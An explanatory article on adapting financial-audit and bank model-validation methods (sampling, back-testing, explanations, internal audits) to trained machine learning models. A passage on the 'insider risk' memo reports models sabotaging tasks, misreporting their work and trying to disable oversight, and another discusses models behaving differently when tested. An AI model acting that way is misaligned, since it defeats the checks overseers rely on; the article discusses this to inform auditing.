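# Using organisational audit methods to check trained machine learning models

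## How organisational audits work and what a trained model is

In an audit, someone independent of the work examines evidence about it against stated criteria. Companies commission audits to show shareholders that their accounts are right, and similar checks exist for food safety, workplaces and airlines. Since the 2010s, accountants, regulators and AI developers have been extending the method to trained models. These are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted automatically using data. Credit scores, tools that rank job applicants and chatbots can all work this way. Audit methods developed around work that people had planned and documented, but nobody writes down the rules a trained model follows.

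The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because the first auditors listened to spoken accounts. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders in large companies could not watch the managers directly, so auditors did it for them. Auditors at first mostly checked past transactions, but from the 1980s they also began to examine companies' processes for risks. AI auditing uses both approaches. Some auditors test a system's outputs on different inputs, and others examine the developer's governance and quality management. Mökander finds the comparison with financial audit useful but warns that analogies can carry assumptions from one field into another unnoticed.

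### The parts of an audit

Every audit has at least three parties, which *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), calls the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. In an audit of supplier payments, the company's management is responsible for the payments, the auditor is the practitioner, and the users are the shareholders and lenders who read the report. The auditor must be independent of management, which is harder when management pays the fee. The users get assurance, which is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to people who could not check for themselves. The accounting scholar Michael Power less flatteringly calls it a "ritual of verification".

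The remaining parts are the subject matter, the criteria, the evidence and the conclusion. A criterion is the written standard the auditor judges the subject matter against, and ICAEW considers one suitable if it is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Shea Brown, of the AI audit firm BABL AI, applies the same test to models. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair, but an auditor can check a claim that it selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance.

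Brown's case relies on ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. The standard separates two further roles that often matter with AI, the party that commissions the work and the party that does the measuring. For example, a regulator might commission an audit, a specialist laboratory might run the tests, and the auditor might then give an opinion on the results. The auditor can give reasonable assurance, by stating a positive conclusion, or weaker, limited assurance, by stating only whether anything came to light that suggests a serious error. Certification, by contrast, is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, person or management system meets a standard.

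### One payment process, tested two ways

A company might pay 4,000 large supplier invoices a year. Its written policy requires a clerk to match each invoice to an order and a delivery note, and then a manager who did not place the order to sign before payment. The manager's signature is a control, meaning a step built into an organisation's work to prevent or catch a failure.

The auditor usually begins with a walkthrough, following one payment from the original order to the ledger entry, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking each person what the policy requires at that point. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US listed companies, states in *AS 2201* that a walkthrough is frequently the most effective way to find where an error could enter.

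The auditor then carries out a test of controls, which checks that the control exists and that staff followed it. The auditor picks 60 of the year's payments at random and checks that each has a signature, dated before the payment, from someone authorised to sign. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* ranks the methods of testing from weakest to strongest evidence: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own. Performing the control again would mean comparing the order, delivery note and invoice to see whether they match.

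In a substantive test, the auditor checks the results directly, whatever the controls were. For a purchase, the auditor checks whether the supplier exists, whether the goods arrived, and whether the company paid the amount on the invoice and recorded it in the right account.

The two tests can give different results. A payment with no signature may still be proper, as the PCAOB notes in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. And when a manager signs forms without reading them, bad payments can have every required signature. For this reason, the PCAOB does not let auditors conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts, and it requires substantive tests on every significant account however good the controls look. An auditor may run both tests on the same 60 payments but must draw a separate conclusion from each test.

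Neither test will find a payment to a supplier that nobody recorded. No sample from the ledger can contain that payment, so the auditor has to start from another source, such as the bank's records of cash going out.

The same division applies to audits of AI. Reading a developer's approval forms and test reports is a test of controls, while running the model on cases and judging its answers is a substantive test.

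### Audit risk and the size of a sample

Auditors decide how much substantive testing they need with a simple formula. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are seriously wrong. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101* it depends on three other risks. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item to serious error before anyone considers the controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls will fail to prevent such an error or catch it in time, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures will miss it. Auditors commonly write the relationship as a product:

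audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, puts inherent risk at 80% because the invoices are complicated, and puts control risk at 50% because the signatures catch about half of serious errors. Detection risk is then 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the auditor's own tests can miss a serious error at most one time in eight. If the auditor had no evidence that the signatures worked, control risk would rise to 100% and detection risk would have to fall to 6.25%, so the auditor's own tests would have to be stricter.

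The PCAOB cautions that the expression is not a complete mathematical formula. The 80% and the 50% are judgements, which an auditor of accounts can base on long experience with similar companies. For a new kind of model there may be little comparable history, and the figure for detection risk will then be only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

The size of the sample follows from a short piece of probability. Suppose a fraction p of all payments lack a signature. The chance that one payment drawn at random is in order is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent draws are all in order is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if p really is that high. For a confidence level C, that means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms, and rounding up to a whole number of items, gives

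n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C at 95% and p at 5%, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 payments with no failures. If the true failure rate were 5% or more, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 59 would be at most one in twenty.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence | Clean cases needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
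| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Audit practice is consistent with the arithmetic. The PCAOB gives an example in which a clean sample of 60 supports a tolerable rate of 5%. The US housing department's inspector general, HUD OIG (2011), tells its auditors to work at 90, 95 or 99% confidence, tolerate a rate of 5 to 10% and accept no exceptions in the sample. At 90% confidence, the formula gives 45 items for a 5% rate and 22 for a 10% rate. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* includes an American accountants' table in which 300 clean items support an upper limit of 1.0%. One failure among the 300 raises that limit to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

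The two formulas are linked because detection risk sets the confidence level the sample must provide. If the auditor in the example relies on a single sample and tolerates 5% of payments being wrong, a detection risk of 12.5% means 87.5% confidence, and 41 payments without an error are enough. Without relying on the signatures, the auditor would need 55, so evidence about controls reduces the sample by 14 payments. The reduction is modest here, but at 95% confidence the required sample is roughly 3/p, where p is the tolerable failure rate. For failures of one in a million, that is about three million cases, too many for an auditor to read by hand. Assurance about very rare failures therefore requires either automated testing on a huge scale or some other kind of evidence.

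### How training produces a model

In conventional software, a programmer writes explicit instructions, such as to stop a payment if the invoice is above the limit and has no second signature. An auditor can read that instruction and compare it with the policy. In *The Machine Learning Audit* (2018), Andrew Clark, then a machine learning auditor at the US bank Capital One, contrasts such instructions with machine learning, in which the computer finds patterns in data without anyone programming them.

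Consider a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. The developer chooses the general form of the program. In a neural network this is a long series of multiplications and additions, with a simple non-linear step between one layer and the next, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. The training program feeds in a past application, the network produces a probability of repayment, and a formula called the loss function measures how far that probability was from what the borrower actually did. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. The training program moves each weight slightly in that direction:

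new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

It repeats this over many examples, often going through the whole collection several times. The developer keeps some past applications out of training and uses them to check that the model has not merely memorised the rest. Chatbot developers first use the same procedure to train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other programs give to its attempts. People choose the data, the form of the network and the loss, but the training procedure sets the weights.

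An auditor can still read a very small model. If the loan model had ten inputs and one weight for each, an auditor could go through it like a scorecard and ask why a postcode counts for so much. A large network may have billions of weights, each of which affects a great many different outputs, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "refuse if unsigned". An auditor with black-box access can only send the model queries, while one with white-box access can inspect its weights and internal activity. White-box access gives the auditor far more to work with, but the auditor still sees arithmetic rather than a procedure like the payment policy.

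In 2018 Clark wrote that no method existed for interpreting a neural network as a whole. Researchers have since learned to connect some patterns of internal activity with recognisable concepts, but they have not produced a complete description of a large model that an auditor could read. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) still lists poorly understood internals among the sources of uncertainty that evaluations leave out.

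The loss rewards good predictions on the training examples, and many different settings of the weights can achieve that. Two networks with equal scores on the developer's tests can give different answers for an applicant unlike any in those tests, and the loss does not determine which network the developer gets.

### Four assumptions about audit evidence

The payment audit worked because several things were true of the payments. Auditing standards do not set these out as a list, but the procedures above depend on them:

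1. A written criterion exists.
2. The auditor can read the working process and trace it to the criterion.
3. The sampled cases represent the cases that matter.
4. The thing examined behaves the same when nobody is observing it, and goes on doing so later.

The company already had a payment policy for the auditor to check against, but for models the criterion is often missing or in dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data but measured different things. Brown saw a related problem in the audits that the European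 Union requires of very large online platforms. The audit firms could check whether a platform had followed its own procedures, but they largely lacked criteria for how its algorithms should behave, and each firm had to develop its own. Of the four difficulties, this looks like the easiest to fix, since people can write criteria, although agreeing on a definition of "safe" may take much longer than agreeing on a payment policy.

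In a walkthrough, auditors read the process and trace it to the policy, which also lets them separate two kinds of fault. In the PCAOB's terms, a control is deficient in design if it would fail even when everyone followed it, and deficient in operation if it is well designed but someone does not carry it out. This distinction is harder to apply to a trained model. The computer carries out the weights exactly, so faults of operation are very rare, and there is no written design to compare with the policy. Accountants have met a milder form of this difficulty with some accounting estimates from complex models. The PCAOB accepts that it might be impossible to design substantive tests of these estimates that are sufficient alone, and it tells auditors to test the controls as well in such cases. That advice is reasonable when the controls limit what the model can do. Records of a careful training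 process are weaker evidence, because a careful process can still produce weights that nobody wanted.

Sampling requires a population to draw from. The ledger was a complete list of recorded payments, and each one had a chance of selection, as the PCAOB requires for a representative sample. A model's population consists mostly of requests that nobody has made yet. A developer can draw test cases from past requests, but the 95% in the formula then applies only to requests like those, not to requests from a new group of users or from an attacker searching for inputs that cause a failure. Brown asks how many inferences (individual runs of a model) would make a sufficient sample when the answers vary from run to run. The formula can give a number only after someone has defined the population that the runs are meant to represent.

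Errors differ in importance as well as frequency. Financial auditors check every one of the largest payments instead of sampling them, since a single error there could matter more than dozens elsewhere. They can identify these payments in advance because the ledger lists the amounts, but it is often hard to know which requests to a model matter most before it has answered. The number of requests also matters, because a model that fails once in a million requests and handles ten million a day fails about ten times a day.

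When a company's program applies a control automatically, the PCAOB lets financial auditors carry forward an earlier test result without repeating the test, provided they can confirm that nobody has changed the program since. It calls this practice benchmarking. The PCAOB also warns that an unchanged program can fail when its surroundings change. Its example is a control designed on the assumption that a file would hold only positive amounts, which stops working once someone posts a negative one. The AI equivalent is drift, a change in inputs or circumstances that makes an earlier test result out of date. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users change their behaviour in response to a model and find uses for it that the developer never tested, so a clean result from before release can go out of date even if the model's weights are fixed.

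A system can also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran, but the cars emitted far more on the road. People had written that software, and investigators could eventually read it. With a trained model, the worry is hidden behaviour, meaning a tendency that questioning the model does not reveal and that may appear only in certain situations. Financial auditors vary the timing and choice of their tests and arrive unannounced to make it harder for staff to prepare. These measures protect an audit of a model only to the extent that the model cannot distinguish a test from ordinary use.

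### The model as a process and the model as an employee

How serious these difficulties are depends partly on what one takes a model to be. Clark treats a model as the product of a business process. He suggests auditing it by following the six steps of CRISP-DM, a standard description of data projects: understanding the business, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. At each step the auditor has something familiar to look for, such as proof that the developer kept separate data for testing. Clark expects this approach to provide, among other things, a high level of assurance that a given algorithm works.

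The expectation is fair for the steps themselves but seems too generous for the model, because checking that the team followed every step is a test of controls on the team. Brown makes the same objection using the example of a hiring model, where an organisation can have excellent documents and still deploy a model whose selections are biased. Clark's own method includes a remedy. The auditor invents loan applicants with different combinations of postcode, income and ethnicity, feeds them to the model several times and looks for unwanted patterns in the answers. This is a substantive test, and the auditor can run it without an explanation of how the model reaches its predictions.

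The rival analogy compares the model with a member of staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies it to US government agencies. The memo comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the AI Policy Network. It defines an insider as someone with authorised access whose actions can do damage, whether or not they mean to. Models on classified networks have such access, and in research settings models have sabotaged tasks, misrepresented what they had done and tried to switch off oversight. The memo recommends measures that resemble personnel security: testing the model under adversarial conditions in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and keeping controls that would stop it from doing harm even if it evaded the tests and monitoring.

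Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, as they partly concede when they note that misbehaviour in contrived experiments need not recur in deployment. The analogy is still a useful reminder that auditors can work without being able to read whatever they audit, since they have never been able to read employees' minds. In the payment process, the company doesn't need to know what the manager was thinking when signing the form. It relies on a limit to what one person can approve, a record of who approved what, and separation of duties, the rule that the person who places an order cannot also approve the payment. These controls can still fail, for example when staff collude or senior managers override the rules, as the PCAOB notes.

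Models differ from employees in ways that make them both harder and easier to audit. Separation of duties works because two people have different weaknesses and each runs a risk in covering for the other. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so whatever leads the first to propose a bad payment may well lead the second to approve it. Models also have no obvious counterpart to the fear of dismissal. An employer assumes that a clerk who has handled 60 invoices sensibly understands what an invoice is, but it is less clear what 60 sensible answers from a model imply about the next one. But an auditor can put the same model through ten thousand invented situations and return it to its starting state after each, which no employer could do with a clerk.

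An auditor who treats a model like an employee stops trying to trace its process to the criterion and relies more on the surrounding controls. This works best where the model has to act through steps such as payments, file transfers or changes to computer code, because each step can be limited, logged and sent to a second person for approval. A hiring model that ranks applicants unfairly, or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, does harm without exceeding its permissions. A log will record the output, but someone still has to judge whether it was good.

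## Model validation in banks

Banks have had to judge the output of quantitative models for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly published broader guidance on managing model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017 (OCC, 2026). The guidance recommended that someone other than the developer check a model before the bank relied on it, just as a payment may require a second signature.

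On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew other documents, including the 1997 credit scoring guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies wrote the new text mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, counts that disclaimer and a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes.

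The agencies now define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They confirm that their principles cover AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the principles apply to a machine learning model that predicts loan defaults. They exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about these systems as a possible step towards further measures.

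### The steps of a validation

A bank starts with an inventory of the models it is using or developing. The inventory has the same role as the ledger in a payment audit. The bank then decides how much scrutiny each model needs, based on its purpose and how much money depends on its output.

Someone independent of the developer validates the model, normally before its first use. The agencies call the standard "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults and enough independence and standing to get them fixed. Unlike the auditor of a company's accounts, the validator often works for the bank. Internal audit separately checks whether the validation was rigorous.

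The validator reviews the model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design makes sense for its purpose, by examining the choice of method, the assumptions, the selection of data and the developer's own tests. In outcomes analysis, the validator compares the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring continues these comparisons as the bank's products, customers and markets change.

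A model may need more validation when a bank changes it or puts it to a new use. The agencies set no fixed interval for this, and the timing depends partly on how often and how much the bank changes the model. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, but the agencies then expect it to consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

Reviewing a model's conceptual soundness is the closest equivalent to an auditor's walkthrough, while outcomes analysis is a substantive test. For models of trading losses, bank supervisors have defined the substantive test precisely and calculated how often it gives the wrong result.

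### Back-testing a value-at-risk model

Value at risk (VaR) estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a given period. If a bank's 99% one-day VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Banks can use VaR models to help determine how much capital they must hold, which gives them a reason to prefer low estimates.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of the international banking standards, requires banks to compare their models' loss estimates with actual results over 250 trading days, about a year. A day on which the loss exceeds the estimate is an exception. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (formerly yellow), and ten or more in the red zone. At five exceptions, the multiplier that sets the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.50 to 1.70. In the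 red zone it rises to 2.00, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

If the model is correct and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probabilities for zero to four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model therefore leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* repeats the calculation for models that understate risk. Such a model might claim to cover 99% of days but really cover only 98%.

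| Share of days the model really covers | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test reliably catches bad models but often misses slightly bad ones. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still falls in the green zone 44% of the time. Moving the boundary to catch more of these models would also reject more correct ones. If supervisors required a sample with no exceptions, as an auditor checking signatures might, they would reject 91.9% of correct models, because even a correct model should have exceptions on 1% of days. The Committee uses three zones because it found no single cut-off that kept both errors low.

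More data would make inaccurate models easier to detect. Under the Committee's rule for other sample sizes, a test over 1,000 trading days would have a green zone of up to 14 exceptions, and the model with 98% coverage would stay in it only about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and the bank's investments and the market may change in that time.

The calculation also assumes that exceptions on different days are independent. Large losses tend to cluster in a crisis, so the real error rates can differ from those in the table. The zones ignore the size of a loss, so a loss of ten times the VaR counts the same as one just above it. To help with this, the Committee requires the bank to explain every exception. It also counts a day with missing figures as an exception, so a bank can't hide a bad result by leaving out the figures.

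Despite these weaknesses, the back-test has the advantage, rare among checks on models, that a supervisor can run it without knowing how the model works. It would therefore apply just as well to a neural network that estimated VaR. The test needs honest records of the losses and a bank willing to act on the results.

### How a faulty model passed review at JPMorgan

In January 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's excess deposits, exceeded both the office's and the bank's VaR limits for four days. They were trading credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a U.S. Senate subcommittee report, found that analysts had judged the existing VaR model too conservative. The bank hurriedly adopted an alternative in late January, while the traders were still over the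 limit.

The new model immediately cut the portfolio's VaR by 50%, which ended the breach and let the traders take more risk. Over the first quarter, the portfolio's net notional size, a measure based on the face value of the contracts, grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank later found that the model relied on error-prone manual data entry and contained formula and calculation errors. The bank returned to the old model on 10 May. The portfolio had lost $2 billion by May and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

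The bank had reviewed the model. CFO, a publication for finance executives, reported from the bank's own inquiry that a risk committee had approved the model and that its calculations ran on spreadsheets. Some risk managers did not think they were independent enough to challenge the office effectively. The OCC received a routine notice that a new model would sharply lower the measured risk, but did not ask why.

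The bank used the model for only about three and a half months, so a back-test might not have caught the errors in time. The outcomes available for a back-test were also unreliable, because the traders had started valuing their positions at favourable prices, which hid part of their losses. On 10 April the office reported an estimated loss of $6 million for the day, and 90 minutes later changed it to $400 million. A validator's choice of figure could determine whether that day counted as an exception.

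The faulty model explains only part of the loss. The traders also broke limits on four other risk measures. From January to April the office recorded more than 330 breaches, and managers mostly ignored them or raised the limits. In February another of the bank's models estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, which staff dismissed as "garbage". The real loss was close to that estimate, although one match is weak evidence that the model was sound.

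### Conceptual soundness in a learned credit model

Someone could have found JPMorgan's formula errors by reading the spreadsheets or repeating the calculation. A learned credit model can have similar errors in the software that supplies its data, and a validator can look for them in the same way. Validators can also still keep the inventory, remain independent and compare predicted defaults with real ones, but conceptual soundness is much harder to assess in a learned model.

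In a traditional scorecard, an analyst might award points for low debt relative to income. If the validator asks why, the analyst can explain that people with little income to spare are more likely to miss payments. This explanation doesn't depend on the bank's own data, so it gives the validator some reason to expect the relationship to hold for new customers.

A learned model might use 300 inputs, and no person chose the relationships between them. Suppose the model predicts that applicants with very large debts will repay more reliably than those with moderate debts. This could be true in general, if people with very large debts tend to be wealthy. But it could also result from the bank's past decisions. If loan officers approved heavily indebted applicants only when they had other strengths, the data would contain no ordinary applicants with very large debts. Back-testing on the old loans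 cannot show which explanation is right, because both fit those loans equally well, but they imply different results if the bank starts lending to a wider group.

The validator can still examine the choices people made, such as which records to use and what counts as a default. Developers can also impose a relationship, for example by requiring that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. The validator can then assess that requirement, though it may make the model less accurate.

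The 2026 guidance allows for this difficulty. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory may matter in some cases, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical in others. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, considers how supervisors in general should respond. It defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a person. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, strict explainability rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced models and could deprive banks of better tools for managing risk. The paper therefore proposes requirements that depend on the model's use, with less transparency needed for an internal chatbot than for a system that directly affects customers. This is a reasonable way to divide effort, but it leaves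 open what a validator should accept as an explanation for a high-stakes model.

### Explanations, challenger models and limits on use

An explanation method estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Many such methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The calculation starts with every input unknown, reveals the inputs one at a time, and averages the change in the prediction that each one causes over every possible order.

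Suppose that 10% of a bank's past applicants had low incomes, and that they all lived in one district where no other applicants lived. An income model, which ignores addresses, predicts that 14% of low earners and 4% of other people will default. An address model, which ignores income, predicts 14% for the district and 4% for everywhere else. The two models make the same prediction for every past applicant, so back-testing on these records cannot distinguish them. The average prediction is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%, so an explanation of a 14% prediction must divide the nine-percentage-point difference between income and address.

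The division depends on how the method fills in an unknown input. If it draws the value at random from all applicants, it gives all nine points to income in the income model and to address in the address model. A validator would want to know this, because scoring people by district can amount to discriminating by ethnicity. But the calculation uses imaginary people, such as low earners living elsewhere, who are unlike anyone in the training data. If the method draws only values that occur together with the known input, income and address get 4.5 points each in both models, so the validator cannot tell the models apart.

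Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions, and a validator who receives only a chart of contributions might not know which question the developer asked. Real inputs seldom match this perfectly, but income, address and credit history often overlap. An explanation is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving that nothing is wrong.

Validators can also build a challenger model, a second and often simpler model for the same task. If a short scorecard predicts defaults almost as well as a neural network, the bank may prefer the scorecard because it is easier to understand. If the models disagree about a group of applicants, the validator can investigate that group, though the disagreement doesn't show which model is right. Agreement is less reassuring when both models were trained on the same records, since they may share the same errors.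 More generally, the agencies advise banks to consider how common data and methods could affect several models at once.

The Basel Committee publishes error rates for back-testing, but the US agencies give none for explanation methods or challenger models and set no threshold that either must meet. The validator has to judge how much weight to give the evidence, and two competent validators could disagree.

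A bank can cap the damage from a wrong model by limiting its use. For example, it might let a new model approve loans of up to $5,000 and send larger applications to staff. This works even if nobody understands the model, as long as the limit applies to something the model does not measure. JPMorgan's VaR limit failed this condition because the bank could end a breach by changing the model. U.S. Senate investigators noted that the bank's investment arm limited the size of its positions in the same instruments, but the Chief Investment Office had no such limits. Such limits could have stopped the portfolio from growing so large, whatever the VaR model showed.

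### Drift and slow outcomes

Banks can notice some kinds of drift in a credit model sooner than others. Sometimes the applicants change, for example when a bank that used to lend through branches starts lending through an app. The bank can notice this immediately by comparing new applications with the training data. Sometimes the applicants look the same but behave differently. If interest rates rise, people with the same incomes and debts as before may default more often, and the bank will discover this only when they miss payments.

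The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect monitoring to show when a model's performance has deteriorated, and they set no expiry date for a validation. If performance has deteriorated, the bank can adjust the model's output, recalibrate the model or rebuild it. How well this works depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. A bank can check a VaR model against actual results every trading day. If a credit model predicts default within 12 months, the bank must wait a year for complete results on the first loans, and by then it may have used the model for thousands more.

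Large numbers of loans partly make up for the delay. If a model predicts a 2% default rate for 10,000 loans, the bank should expect 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 14 if the loans are independent. A total of 250 would be more than three standard deviations too high. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the extra 50 might reflect the economy and not a fault specific to the model. Because of this, 10,000 loans from one year can be closer to one independent observation than to 10,000. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can check the model's approvals much better than its refusals.

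### Rare harms and open-ended text

Even a large number of decisions may be too few to show whether a rare harm has become more common. Suppose a fraud model wrongly freezes an account in one in 100,000 decisions, and the bank makes 50,000 decisions a year. The bank should expect one such error every two years, and about 61% of years will have none. If the error rate doubles, about 37% of years will still have none, so a year without these errors is weak evidence that the model has not become worse.

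A validator can compare a prediction of default with whether the borrower defaulted, but open-ended text may have no outcome to check against. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether to combine several debts into one loan, more than one answer may be acceptable, and a customer who follows bad advice may never find out that it was bad. The validator needs a written standard for a good answer and people or another model to grade the answers against it, so the test result depends on the graders as well as the chatbot. The chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may update it after validation.

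The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November 2026, covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems that outperform people. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework does not bind banks. It suggests adapting the frequency and independence of validation and monitoring to systems whose answers vary or which change continuously. Banks may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. This is sensible, but the bank in the fraud example could follow the advice and still see nothing wrong for a year.

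The framework also emphasises limiting what a system can do. The OCC (2026) advises examiners that a bank may classify risk by the consequences of failure and the amount of human oversight, regardless of the system's technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. For some uses, a person might approve each output before the bank acts on it, while for others a person might monitor the system and step in when necessary. Approval suits a letter to a customer, because the reviewer reads exactly what the customer will read. But a reviewer with thousands of letters a day may approve them without reading them, as a manager might with payment forms.

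## Internal audits of AI projects at Google and AstraZeneca

Banks validate their models partly because supervisors expect it. Most other companies have had no such supervisor for AI, and some have designed their own checks, usually to find out whether a project follows the company's published ethical principles. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and seven colleagues (2020) proposed a detailed procedure for such checks. Eight of the nine worked at Google, and the other, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, of which Google is a partner. They wanted a dedicated team of employees to audit an AI system before its launch, when the company could still change or abandon it. They illustrated the procedure with an invented company and gave no results from a real Google product.

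### A procedure built from other industries' methods

The group borrowed most of its tools from industries with long safety records. Aerospace engineers use design checklists and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways a design could fail, work out the consequences and decide which failures to prevent first. US law requires medical device makers to control each stage of design and document it in a design history file. How much control a device needs depends on its intended use, so a brain implant needs far more than a tongue depressor. Raji and colleagues also adopted finance's practice of giving internal auditors free access to a company's people and records.

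Their audit has five stages:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people building it, and begin the FMEA | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | Checklist, model card, datasheet |
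| Testing | Try inputs likely to cause failures and rate each risk | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan changes | Final risk analysis, plan of remedies, design history file, audit report |

A model card describes a model's intended use and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains.

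In the worked example, a photo booth company wants a model that takes a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, it seems that little could go wrong beyond disappointing some customers. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth could exclude some autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less usual. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger. In tests, the detector works worse for under-represented groups. The auditors and engineers could respond by retraining the model on more varied photographs, asking customers for permission and leaving the automatic trigger off by default.

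The other invented client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The auditors test the tool on varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. Raji and colleagues think the company might reasonably pause or cancel this project.

The auditors run the model, so the procedure includes substantive tests as well as checks on paperwork. But they estimate the likelihood of each failure partly from how often it occurs when they are trying to cause it. If 12 of 40 photographs chosen to confuse the smile detector do confuse it, the detector won't necessarily fail for 30% of customers. To estimate the failure rate among customers, the auditors would need a random sample of photographs from working booths, and no such photographs exist before launch.

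The criteria are also incomplete, because auditors cannot tell from a principle of "fairness" how large a gap between younger and older customers is acceptable. Raji and colleagues recognise that engineers will ask for thresholds and suggest developing them on the model of safety engineering, but propose no figures.

### Why output is hard to trace to requirements

Aerospace engineers can trace each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. Raji and colleagues give several reasons this is difficult with AI. An AI team may never have written its requirements down, and it tends to work in quick rounds of trial and revision instead of completing a specification first. It may not know where all the data in a large dataset came from. Even with good records, nobody can easily say what a given model weight means, let alone which requirement it serves.

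Models also mix their sources of data, so engineers cannot change one part in isolation. If they add photographs of older people to improve the smile detector, training may also adjust weights that affect its answers for younger people. Fixing one audit finding can therefore cause a fault elsewhere, so the auditors would have to repeat tests that the model had already passed.
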